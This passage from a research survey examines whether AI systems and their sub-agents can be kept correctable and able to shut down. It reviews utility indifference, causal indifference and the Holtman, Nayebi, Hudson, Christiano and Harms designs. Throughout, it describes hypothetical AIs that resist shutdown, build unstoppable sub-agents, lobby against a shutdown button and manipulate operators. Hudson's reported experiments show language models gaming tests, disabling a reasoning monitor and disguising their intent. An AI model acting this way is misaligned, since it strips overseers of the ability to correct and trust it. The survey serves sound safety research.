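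One of the requirements therefore has to be relaxed. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort the AI should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. The amount can't be unlimited, because the AI might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. But if the AI may give up at most 1 unit of utility for a stop feature, it will install one that lowers utility by 0.1 and refuse one that lowers it by 2, even if the machine could kill somebody without it.

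*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) places the fourth requirement outside its scope. It describes a definition by Thornley that requires, among other things, that an agent shut down when somebody presses the button and not try to prevent or cause a press. Whether a design that meets this definition would stop the cranes depends on what "shut down" covers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps the fourth requirement, calling it "corrigible progeny", and lists inheritance among the things that indifference fails to ensure.

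### Why not simply penalise unstoppable machines?

In the building example, a penalty would work if the programmers put it in the *normal* utility function. A penalty of 1 would reduce the utility of the unstoppable machines to 99, so the AI would build the stoppable ones. The correction wouldn't cancel this penalty, because it subtracts only the shutdown value.

Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties, as they do penalties for deception, because the AI would still have a reason to look for loopholes. On the building site, it might design cranes whose stop button takes a week to work. They consider the search a sign of bad design even if the programmers expect it to find nothing, because a more capable AI might get around limits that looked solid to its makers. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating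 coil. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to look for loopholes.

This objection is strongest when the AI has a lot to gain. The 2015 paper makes the argument about an AI that wants to stop its programmers from replacing its goal because it could lose nearly everything it values if they did. An indifferent AI saves only 0.1 by skipping a stop feature, so looking for a loophole might not be worth the effort. But it might be if the AI could reuse the loophole in thousands of machines, or if the penalty ruled out a valuable project altogether.

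### Choosing a sub-agent as choosing an ordinary option

Even a perfectly enforced rule about sub-agents would leave a gap. In the 2017 post *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong argues that in most simple models a choice between sub-agents can be rewritten as a choice between ordinary options, and vice versa.

His example is an AI that maximises paperclips, but whose operators may later change its goal to staples. It has money to invest in two companies, General Paperclips and Staples United, and the best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it. In the first scenario, the AI buys shares in General Paperclips and either gives up the right to sell them or keeps the option to exchange them for shares in Staples United. In the second, the AI leaves the investing to a sub-agent, which can be either a pure paperclip maximiser or a corrigible agent that the operators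 can switch to staples.

Locking up the shares has the same result as building the pure paperclip maximiser, because operators who later wanted staples could not switch to them in either case. Yet a rule that allows only corrigible sub-agents would forbid the maximiser and still let the AI lock up the shares. Similarly, on the building site, the AI could make every crane stoppable and still use the cranes to lay foundations that suit only an office block.

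The two choices differ more outside a simple model. Locked shares stay where they are, while a paperclip maximiser can adapt, acquire more resources and resist anyone who tries to stop it. A rule about sub-agents could therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes, even though it couldn't preserve the operators' ability to change course.

Armstrong then adds two options that make the problem worse. In the table, "or" means the AI can still choose between the two results later.

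| Option | What the AI does | Paperclip score | Staple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buys shares in General Paperclips and can't sell them | 100 | 0 |
| B | Buys the same shares but can exchange them later | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C | Gets slightly more of General Paperclips, but destroys Staples United and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | Does similar damage but keeps some choice | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

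Suppose the operators are almost certain to switch the AI's goal from paperclips to staples. Option C would be a catastrophe by the AI's new goal, but an AI that considers only paperclips will still prefer C to A or B. A general preference for flexibility wouldn't help, because D leaves open a wider range of staple scores than B does. Armstrong concludes that the AI must already care at least a little about staples and every other goal it might later receive.

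### How much would the AI have to care?

The answer depends on how large the harm is compared with the AI's gain. Suppose the AI's total score is its paperclip score plus a fraction, w, of the staple score it could reach after a switch. Option B is then worth 100 + 100w, C is worth 101 − 1,000,000w, and D is worth 101 − 999,000w. B is the best option once w is slightly more than one in a million.

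Such a small amount of caring wouldn't protect the building site. If the AI gave the shutdown value a weight of one in a million, the −1000 for unstoppable machines would count as only −0.001, and the AI would still build them to gain 0.1. The weight would have to be more than 1 in 10,000 to stop it. A faint concern for future goals prevents only harms that are enormous compared with what the AI gains by causing them.

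Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the correction subtract slightly less than the full value of the new goal. They propose this to make the corrective reward more stable, but it would have a similar effect. If the correction subtracted 99 per cent of the shutdown value, and the chance of a press were 10 per cent, the unstoppable machines would be worth 100 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 1000 = 99. The AI would then build the stoppable ones, which would still be worth 99.9. But it would no longer be completely indifferent to the button. If it already had unstoppable machines, a press would reduce its score by 10, so it would have a reason to prevent one.

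Arbital considers giving the two goals fixed weights instead, so that the AI always acts as if the button had a 25 per cent chance of being pressed. The AI would then take the shutdown value into account when choosing its machines, but the problem with the mechanical arm would return. If an asteroid were approaching, the AI could arrange for the button to be pressed only if the asteroid hit, and would calculate as if this made a hit less likely. Later designs are meant to keep the concern for shutdown without this error.

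### Does it have to be every goal?

Armstrong's conclusion depends on his assumption that giving the AI extra options should never lead to a worse expected result. If designers could keep options such as C out of the AI's reach, it wouldn't need to care about staples to avoid them. That may be possible for a simple machine, but it is much harder for an AI that can invent plans its designers haven't thought of.

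The number of goals also depends on the kind of correction the operators want to make. With a shutdown button, the AI needs to care about only one other goal, shutting down well. If operators can give it any goal they like, nobody can list the possibilities in advance. Some may be opposites, such as expanding Staples United and closing it down. The AI can still prepare for both, because it needs to preserve its ability to do whichever the operators choose. Owning shares it can vote or sell, for example, would help with either.

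The AI also doesn't necessarily need a separate concern for each goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* penalises changes to a varied set of auxiliary goals, and option C would probably do badly on most of them, since most goals require the world to remain intact. The penalty would be less useful for choosing between A and B, because the difference between them matters mainly to somebody who wants staples.

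A test based only on obedience wouldn't be enough. *Human Control* calls an AI non-obstructive if, across a range of goals that people might have, letting it run leaves them at least as well off as shutting it down at that point. An AI could choose option C, obey every later command and still count as non-obstructive, because shutting it down afterwards wouldn't restore the world. A further condition, caution, rules this out by requiring that people be no worse off than a neutral level if the AI shuts down. But *Human Control* defines that level by what people actually value, which supports Armstrong's claim that the AI must take account of more than its present goal.

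Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about what this means for corrigibility. One argued that making an AI care about what its operators want is a separate, unsolved problem, and that corrigibility is for AI systems that *don't* care. Another suspected it may be easier to build an AI that learns to want what somebody else wants than one that lets operators interfere in pursuit of goals it doesn't share. If Armstrong is right, the first reader's distinction is hard to maintain, because an AI that cares nothing for its operators' future goals can obey every command and still leave them with no useful commands to give.

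## Designs meant to make sub-agents accept correction

Utility indifference stops an AI from interfering with its shutdown button, but it also removes the AI's reason to make sure the button can stop the machines it builds. Several researchers have since tried to restore that reason without bringing back the interference. Any such design has to deal with the term "sub-agent", which can't appear in a formula until someone defines it.

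### A penalty that the correction can't cancel

Holtman tested his design in a simulated car factory. In each time step, the managing AI can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 until people press the button that bans petrol cars and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The AI can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later ban. If the AI doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. Without a correction, the AI lobbies for delay, because ten petrol cars earn 20 in a step before the ban, while ten electric cars earn 10 in a step after it.

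Holtman adds a correction to the AI's reward at the moment of the press:

f = V(normal) − V(shutdown)

V(normal) is what the AI could still have earned if nobody had pressed the button, and V(shutdown) is what it can expect to earn under the rewards that apply after the press. The correction closely resembles the one Soares and colleagues studied, except that the AI calculates it when the button is pressed. The corrected AI stopped lobbying, but it also invested as if the ban would never come. In one run, it gave up a step of production to improve its petrol line just before the press and never used the improvement.

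Holtman then let the AI build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, with its own sub-agent in charge. One version of this sub-agent stops when the managing AI sends a signal, and the other goes on building petrol cars whatever happens. Both cost the same to build. The corrected AI was indifferent between them, which is the failure Soares and colleagues had proved on paper.

To break the tie, Holtman adds a second term, this time to the *normal* reward:

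g = −10,000 if V(shutdown) is below 5, and 0 otherwise

The AI now has to keep itself in a position where it could do reasonably well after a ban. The correction leaves the penalty in place, as it does any penalty in the normal reward. The penalty also gives the AI no new reason to lobby, because the imagined future for which the correction compensates the AI includes the same penalty, so the timing of the press makes no difference.

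The totals here assume that the factory runs for ever and that each step's reward is discounted to 0.9 of the one before, as Holtman does. If nobody can stop the second line after the ban, the AI earns 10 a step from electric cars and loses 20 a step from petrol cars, for a total of −100. That is far below 5, so the penalty applies. If the line stops one step after the ban, the AI loses the 20 only once and its total is 80. In the simulation, the AI with the penalty built the stoppable line.

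But the penalty is coarse. In the same example, an unstoppable line that made only four petrol cars a step would lose 8 a step and leave the AI with 2, for a total of 20. The penalty wouldn't apply, so the AI would again be indifferent to whether anyone could stop the line. The added term protects a minimum level of success after the press, and it protects a stop function only where losing it would push the AI below that minimum.

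Holtman also tried applying 90 per cent of the correction, so that the AI would care slightly about what happened after a ban. The AI built the stoppable line but lobbied twice to delay the button press.

None of these versions covers the sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because it never completes a car. Holtman considers penalising every unstoppable sub-agent, but the designers would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. He imagines the AI starting and subsidising a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for the AI's petrol cars. After a ban, the AI would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

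Another of his suggestions needs no such definition inside the AI. If the AI buys parts for its sub-agents, society could make those with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. An AI that was indifferent to shutdown would then buy the stoppable parts to save money. This might work for heavy machinery, but it would be harder for software, because an AI could write the sub-agent itself or delete the stop function from a copy.

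The formal proof covers the AI's own behaviour, showing that it acts exactly as if it had only the normal rewards, including the added penalty, until the button is pressed, and only the shutdown rewards afterwards. The proof assumes that the AI can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that the world doesn't react to which reward function the AI has. Holtman claims that the design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, but for the one about sub-agents he relies on his informal argument that an AI will want sub-agents it can stop.

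The simulation offers that argument little support, since the AI had no preference among sub-agents until Holtman added the penalty. It isn't strong evidence against the argument either, because the simulated AI could predict its whole future and so had no use for the flexibility that Holtman expects an uncertain AI to value.

### Preparing for a request without trying to influence it

A design called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, changes how the AI reasons about the button. Carey and Everitt analyse it in *Human Control*. The AI chooses the plan with the highest value of:

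E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

Here "do" means that the AI imagines an outside intervention setting the human's request, so nothing the AI did could have caused or prevented it. The AI plans for both cases and gives each a fixed weight, regardless of how likely a real request is.

For the machines on the building site, the formula gives 100 − 1000 = −900 if they are unstoppable and 99.9 if they are stoppable, so the AI builds stoppable ones. It still gains nothing by hiding the button, because hiding it would change only the chance of a press, which isn't in the formula.

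The design also removes the AI's reason to build the mechanical arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. If an outside intervention keeps the button unpressed, the coin could still have landed either way, so the AI expects 5 with or without the arm.

In the model, shutdown means that the AI *and all its sub-agents* have stopped. The AI's shutdown reward is 0 if this happens and −k if any of them is still running. *Human Control* proves that with a large enough k, the AI will obey requests, as long as at least one obedient plan exists and the human stays able to make the right request.

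To see how large k must be, suppose the normal reward always lies between −100 and 100. A plan that leaves a 1 per cent chance of something running after a shutdown request scores at most 100 − 0.01k. An obedient plan scores at least −100, so it is certain to score higher if k is more than 20,000. If the chance of a failed shutdown is only one in a million, k has to be more than 200 million.

Soares and colleagues left open how much an AI should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and in this example the answer depends on k. With k above 200 million, the AI would sacrifice everything it could achieve on the building site to remove a one-in-a-million chance that a crane would miss the signal. With a smaller k, it would tolerate some unreliable cranes. The theorem establishes that a sufficient penalty exists, but the designers still have to choose one that leaves the AI useful.

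Causal indifference requires a much weaker assumption than utility indifference does. It assumes only that at least one of the AI's available first actions leaves shutdown possible, because the AI has a reason to choose such an action. The AI also has a reason to care about sub-agents that its sub-agents build, since shutdown covers them all.

Someone still has to determine whether all the sub-agents have stopped. Carey and Everitt say that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown, and that switching off a system directly may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other agents. Causal indifference gives the AI a motive to stop those agents, but only the ones that the definition of shutdown covers. If the definition missed Holtman's engine-making sub-agent, for example, the AI would have no reason to stop it.

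The design also doesn't account for whether the human has the information to make a good request. In one example, an operator wants the AI to shut down in half of all cases and, unless manipulated, asks for shutdown in exactly those cases. If manipulation brings any extra reward, the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request it receives. The operator's expected utility is −0.25, worse than if the AI had shut down. Causal indifference doesn't discourage this, because the AI evaluates its plans as if its own behaviour had no effect on the request.

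The same gap extends to sub-agents, because causal indifference gives an AI a reason to build obedient sub-agents but no reason to make them honest about whether people should stop them. An AI might build one that always halts on command but is very good at talking people out of giving the command. That sub-agent would score perfectly in both of the cases the AI imagines.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that closes the gap with three constraints. The human must always ask for shutdown when letting the AI continue would be worse, the AI and its sub-agents must always obey, and shutdown itself must not leave people below a neutral level. An AI under these constraints couldn't build the persuasive sub-agent. But to apply them directly, it would need to know what the human really values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI with that knowledge could simply pursue those values and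 would need instructions much less.

### Comparing only outcomes of the same length

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes Thornley's proposal as a decision procedure that compares only histories of the same length. An agent that manages a building site might prefer a finished office block in week 10 to a half-finished one in week 10. But it would have no preference between either outcome and a shutdown in week 2, so it wouldn't use resources to delay the shutdown.

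This removes a motive for the agent to keep itself running, but whether it helps with sub-agents depends on what counts as the end of a history. Suppose a history ends when the managing AI shuts down. Leaving the stop feature out of the cranes saves 0.1 whether that happens in week 2 or week 10, so the unstoppable cranes do better in both comparisons. If the AI also values what happens after its own shutdown, they have the further advantage of finishing the offices.

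Suppose instead that a history lasts until every crane has stopped. Unstoppable cranes can't produce a history that ends in week 2, so a project that stops then has nothing to be compared with. That leaves two projects that run until week 10, and the cranes without a stop feature are still better by 0.1. Under either definition, the AI has no reason to add a stop feature. Thornley admits that it is hard to guarantee that such an agent's sub-agents will be shutdownable.

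Hudson argues that the proposal can make an agent perform less well. Hudson also argues that it doesn't fully ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. If the managing AI had a one-in-a-million chance of still running after people pressed the shutdown button, it would plan for the following weeks as seriously as if it were certain to be running, and might choose machines that suit those weeks. Hudson states this second criticism only briefly, but it would matter a great deal for sub-agents, since an AI can rarely be certain that a command will reach every machine.

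### Ranking obedience above the task

The designs of Holtman and Taylor both try to balance what an AI gains from its work against what happens when it shuts down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi keeps safety and the task separate, and gives safety so much more weight that the task can never override it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

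- U₁, deference, is 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- U₂, access to the off switch, is 0 if the switch stays as likely to work as before, and falls as low as −1 if that likelihood changes.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact, is 0 if the agent's ability to achieve various other goals stays the same, and falls as low as −1 if it changes.
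- U₅, the task, lies between −B and B.

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅, with large enough gaps between them. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. With these weights, the agent always asks for approval before acting. If it waits for approval, it scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. If it acts without asking, it scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if everything else goes well.

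This agent asks because asking is worth more to it than anything it could gain by not asking. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want or to trust their judgment. But someone has to consider every request. An operator who approves everything gets little protection. Nayebi gives an example in which a fully corrigible agent with such an operator produces a task utility of −2. An AI that ran thousands of sub-agents could easily generate more requests than people could read.

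Nayebi adds sub-agents when extending the model to many rounds. The agent can now "spawn" a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. Nayebi calls the agent corrigible if it shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with the off switch or increase the expected loss of human control, and spawns only sub-agents that meet the same conditions in every later round. This definition is recursive, like the one in the 2015 paper. Including prompts is a useful addition because an AI can start a new agent just by giving instructions to an existing model.

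The main theorem puts a limit on the probability that the agent fails at any time during T rounds:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

ε combines the errors in the learned utilities with the shortfall in the agent's planning. C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get larger. γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one.

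The final factor makes the limit weak for long tasks. The theorem also requires the weights to create safety margins larger than the most that later rounds could add or subtract. Nayebi notes that increasing α₁ can secure the margin for deference only if γ is below 1/2. For higher values of γ, he suggests clipping the rewards, or capping extreme values.

The condition on U₄ is stricter. Its safety margin is less than α₄, but the maximum change from later rounds is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), because the four largest weights add up to more than 4α₄. The margin can be large enough only if γ is below 1/9, unless the designers lower that maximum by clipping or some other method.

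With γ at 0.1, the agent values the next round only a tenth as much as this one. If ε × C is one in a million, the theorem limits the probability of failure to about 1.1 per cent over five rounds. Over seven rounds the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything. If clipping made a γ of 0.9 possible with the same ε × C, the limit would reach about 34 per cent after 100 rounds. A real agent might fail much less often than these limits allow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

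Applying the result to sub-agents raises a more basic problem. The theorem counts three kinds of failure, all by the original agent: acting without approval or switching itself off, lying, and taking an irreversible step. It doesn't count a spawned sub-agent ignoring a shutdown command. Nayebi instead defines spawning so that every sub-agent inherits the five utilities, which assumes the property that the managing AI on the building site had no reason to provide.

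The assumption may be reasonable if designers control the only mechanism for starting sub-agents and can make it copy the utilities exactly. Even then, each sub-agent adds another chance of failure. If 100 sub-agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. Copies are likely to share learned errors, so their failures probably wouldn't be independent. Failures might then occur on fewer occasions, but more sub-agents would fail together.

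An AI could also try to check a sub-agent before starting it. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, it is possible to build an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes running. A perfect checker would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, which no general method can determine.

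This result doesn't stop a maker from verifying particular sub-agents, or from using only a simple type that it knows how to check. Nayebi also proves that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps, so a maker might be able to approve crane software for one shift, then check it again before the next.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method is meant to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes an agent that moves around a grid towards a target. It has to cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. If the designers penalise refusing a request, the agent goes out of its way to press the button first. If they reward accepting one, it goes back to the tile to trigger a request.

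Hudson starts by making refusal free. Every action a comes in two versions: a₀, which refuses any change to the agent's goal, and a₁, which accepts it. Shutdown counts as such a change. The agent then receives a new reward:

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0

Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s and refuses any change. The agent receives this amount whether it accepts or refuses, plus a bonus δ if it accepts. It gets the whole reward when it chooses the action, and rewards from later steps don't affect its choice.

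The table shows how this might work on the grid, with a bonus of 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 3 | 11 |
| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent would refuse shutdown, or press the button if it couldn't refuse. Under the new goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown, because the detour to the button takes time and is pointless when the agent can refuse without penalty.

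Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible if the original goal doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. Hudson also proves that, until the first request for a change, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. This second result assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Hudson notes that the agent has no reason to avoid actions that prevent changes without setting back its goal, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update system always sets that goal back.

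This basic version doesn't solve the problem of sub-agents. On the building site, adding the same bonus to both kinds of crane still leaves the unstoppable ones ahead by 0.1. The managing AI would accept its own shutdown but leave those cranes running.

Hudson therefore adds two features to make the goal recursively corrigible. The agent can refuse changes to every agent that descends from it, as well as to itself. A stoppable sub-agent then no longer looks less valuable just because people might stop it. The agent also receives a penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent:

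R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P if a is in A_NRC, and Q(s, a) otherwise

A_NRC is the set of actions that create agents that are not recursively corrigible. The penalty, δ_P, must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q. Hudson then applies the earlier transformation to this penalised goal:

R_RC(s, aᵢ) = Q_P(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_P(s, a₀) if i = 0

Here Q_P is the value of an action under the penalised goal. If Q ranges from 0 to 100 and the penalty is 101, the unstoppable cranes are worth 100 − 101 = −1. The AI would rather do nothing, which is worth 0, than build them, but it will build the stoppable cranes, which are worth 99.9.

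Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and, until someone requests a change, performs as well as the *penalised* goal. That comparison excludes any benefit from building unstoppable agents. In the building-site example, the loss is only 0.1. But if only an unstoppable machine could do the job, the AI would have to give up the job, and by the theorem's measure it would still have lost no performance.

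The result depends on knowing A_NRC. Hudson takes this set as given and says a comprehensive definition of which actions create agents is beyond the scope of the work. For the short term, Hudson suggests approximating the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss crane software that an AI writes line by line, a company it hires, or an existing model it instructs with a prompt.

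If Hudson's set wrongly includes a harmless action, the agent can't usefully take that action. If the set leaves out a way of making an unstoppable agent, the agent faces no penalty for using that method and may choose it to save resources. Loopholes like this made Soares and colleagues distrust penalties. The set also requires a yes-or-no answer, but an AI may have to decide about software that will probably accept correction and has a small chance of refusing it.

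Another risk is that the designers must give the agent an effective way to refuse changes, and the recursive version extends that power to all its descendants. The method then relies on the agent preferring not to use it. If training produced the wrong goal, the agent would already have the means to protect it. Hudson argues that a neural network may start out without long-term goals and acquire them only if training encourages them, but doesn't claim to be certain.

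### What Hudson's experiments tested

In the first experiment, Hudson trained agents on a grid with two tiles. Each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent first pressed a button to disable that tile. One tile represented an authorised shutdown request and the other an unauthorised one. The agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised tile. Hudson trained each design 64 times from different random starting points.

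Agents with the transformed goal accepted the authorised shutdown in 89 per cent of tests when both tiles were active, and in 92 per cent when only the authorised one was. These rates are about as high as possible, because a request had a 90 per cent chance of occurring. None of the other designs reached 10 per cent. Forcing agents to obey requests taught many of them to prevent the requests. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button that disabled authorised requests in 62.5 and 79.7 per cent of the tests.

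The second experiment used agents that earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If they picked an unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received a request to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents rejected about 95 per cent of these changes in the reported tests, while agents with the transformed goal rejected none. A large reward for accepting changes worked almost as well, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit that would trigger a change.

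Hudson also tested the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them in the instructions that another model would monitor their reasoning and that they would be shut down if it detected an intention to cheat. Some models also learned that they could disable the monitor. In the last condition, Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt. The table gives averages for the three models.

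| Behaviour | Ordinary goal, no way to disable the monitor | Ordinary goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformation changed what the models did to avoid shutdown, but they kept cheating, as expected, because it preserves the original goal of passing the tests. This is encouraging evidence that current models can act on a description of the transformed goal. It doesn't show that they would keep to such a goal after training, or when the prompt doesn't explain it.

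The three experiments tested whether an agent would accept its own shutdown or a change to its own goal. None involved an agent that could create another agent, so they provide no direct evidence about whether sub-agents would accept correction. A suitable test could let the grid agent build a helper with or without a stop function, as Holtman's factory AI could. A_NRC would include only some of the ways to build the helper.

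### Where each design leaves the problem

| Design | What it assumes about sub-agents | Support so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman's correction with an added penalty | An AI will usually want sub-agents it can stop | A proof about the AI's own behaviour, and a simulation in which it built a stoppable assembly line | Sub-agents that make only parts of a banned product, or that do too little harm to trigger the penalty |
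| Causal indifference, as analysed in *Human Control* | The definition of shutdown covers every sub-agent | A proof that the AI obeys if the penalty for incomplete shutdown is large enough and people remain able to make the right request | Sub-agents that obey requests but mislead the people who make them |
| Thornley's comparison of histories of the same length | No specific assumption | An argument that the agent won't pay to delay its own shutdown | Any stop feature that costs something to include |
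| The ranked utilities in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | Every sub-agent inherits all five utilities | A limit on the probability that the original agent fails | Failures by the sub-agents themselves, and tasks with many rounds |
| Hudson's recursive transformation | The designers know which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible | A proof that depends on that knowledge, and three experiments on the basic version, none with sub-agents | Ways of creating an agent that the designers failed to list |

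## Whether deference as the main motive would cover sub-agents

The designs of Holtman, Taylor, Nayebi and Hudson all start with an agent that has some other task and add terms to make it accept correction. Any sub-agent those terms don't cover is a loophole. Some researchers would instead make deference the agent's main motive. Such an AI would build an office block only because its principal wanted one. It would count a crane that nobody could stop as a failure, even if nobody had thought to forbid such a crane.

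### An agent that wants its principal to stay in control

In a post also called *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) uses the word more broadly than Soares and colleagues do. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed and keep effective control of his resources. He also wants them to ensure that his AI systems, which would include any systems they build, keep doing all this.

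Christiano's agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the agent itself. When she presses the off button, she wants it to turn off, so it does. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it would keep deferring however much it learned, because an agent that knew all her preferences would know that she wants it off now.

He contrasts this with an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and defers to her only to advance them. Such an agent has a reason to resist her if its values differ slightly from hers. An agent that serves her present wishes can be wrong about many of them and still predict correctly that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

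One version of the agent predicts how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the managing AI on the building site considered leaving the stop feature out of its crane software, it would predict that the principal would object, and put the feature in. Nobody would have to define "sub-agent" first, because the AI could make the same kind of prediction about hiring a firm or paying for Holtman's hobby club.

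This protection depends on the principal's judgment, though. If she is in a hurry, she may be happy with cranes that nobody can stop, and the agent serves her short-term preferences. She may also have no useful opinion about a sub-agent whose software she can't understand.

### Whether errors shrink or grow

Christiano expects small errors in such an agent to correct themselves as it builds successors. His argument has three steps:

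1. Agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it.
2. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that she would like the approximation to get better.
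3. Its successors should therefore be closer to what she wants, and have the same reason to improve the agents they build.

He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Designers would have to get the first agent into the valley but wouldn't have to place it exactly.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose each new generation adds an error of 1. A corrigible agent halves its inherited error before passing it on, but only if its own error is 3 or less. An agent with a larger error no longer understands correction well enough to want it.

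| Generation | Error if nobody corrects it | Error if each agent halves what it inherited | The same, but generation 4 adds an error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.88 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.97 | 5.88 |

With steady correction, the error stays below 2 no matter how many generations follow. But a single bad generation ends the correction, and the error then grows as fast as it would in any other agent.

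The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the managing AI is wrong about what the principal wants, it is still willing to listen when she corrects it, but an error about when to listen can prevent its own correction. Suppose the AI has learned that a stop command doesn't count while concrete is being poured, because stopping then would ruin the foundations. The principal might agree with that on most days. But the AI will build the exception into every crane, and if she tries to remove it during a pour, the AI will ignore her.

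Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would send it out of the valley, and says the task is to design agents whose likely successors stay inside. He also sets aside whether the AI's predictions remain reliable in situations unlike its training. He considers adversarial training the most plausible solution to that problem. He calls his argument "not at all formal", and it is best read as a reason to expect some errors to shrink.

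Deference also has a drawback, because an uncorrectable sub-agent can be useful for making commitments, as with the hospital that wanted to make itself unable to pay ransoms. A reader of Christiano's post asked how AI systems could trust one another's promises if their human principals could always overrule them. For example, an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties can't take orders from either. One reply was to make that AI correctable by a court, but then someone has to set up a court that both parties trust. Another was to bind the human principals by some other means and let each of them use an ordinary corrigible AI.

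### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further in a 2024 series of posts. He proposes Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), training an AI whose only final goal is to keep its principal able to correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) turns this into a research plan for large AI models. The agent it describes would keep itself running only so that the principal has a working tool, and would gather resources only as the principal directs and for the principal's use.

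Much of the proposal consists of short stories that could serve as training examples. In one, the principal tells the agent to build a computer-chip factory and suggests that it copy itself to speed up the work. The agent resists at first, because any mistake in its thinking could spread through the copies. When the principal insists, the agent checks three times that the principal understands the risks. It then makes the copies and tests each one for general flaws and for corrigibility *to the principal*. Potham and Harms say the agent tests for corrigibility because creating agents without it is a reliable way to take power from the principal.

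Harms's agent would probably also build fewer sub-agents. In another of his 2024 stories, the agent has to do the laundry and realises it could hire a cheap service and use the time to earn more than the fee. The principal isn't there to ask, so the agent does the laundry itself. Harms explains that complicated plans are more likely to have consequences that the principal didn't foresee.

A sub-agent with an independent goal reduces the principal's power. Suppose she is equally likely to want offices, a clinic or a school, and scores 1 if she gets what she wants. She always scores 1 if she can redirect the cranes, but only a third of the time if the cranes will only build offices. An excavator that digs for the sake of digging has a similar effect, because she can no longer direct part of the site, whichever building she wants.

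Suppose the AI is certain that she wants offices. An AI that aimed to satisfy her would expect a score of 1 from either kind of crane, and would leave out the stop feature to save a little work. Harms's agent is meant to judge her power over a range of goals she *might* have, whatever it believes about her actual goal. It would still rate the fixed cranes at a third, so it would still have a reason to build correctable ones even when confident about what she wants.

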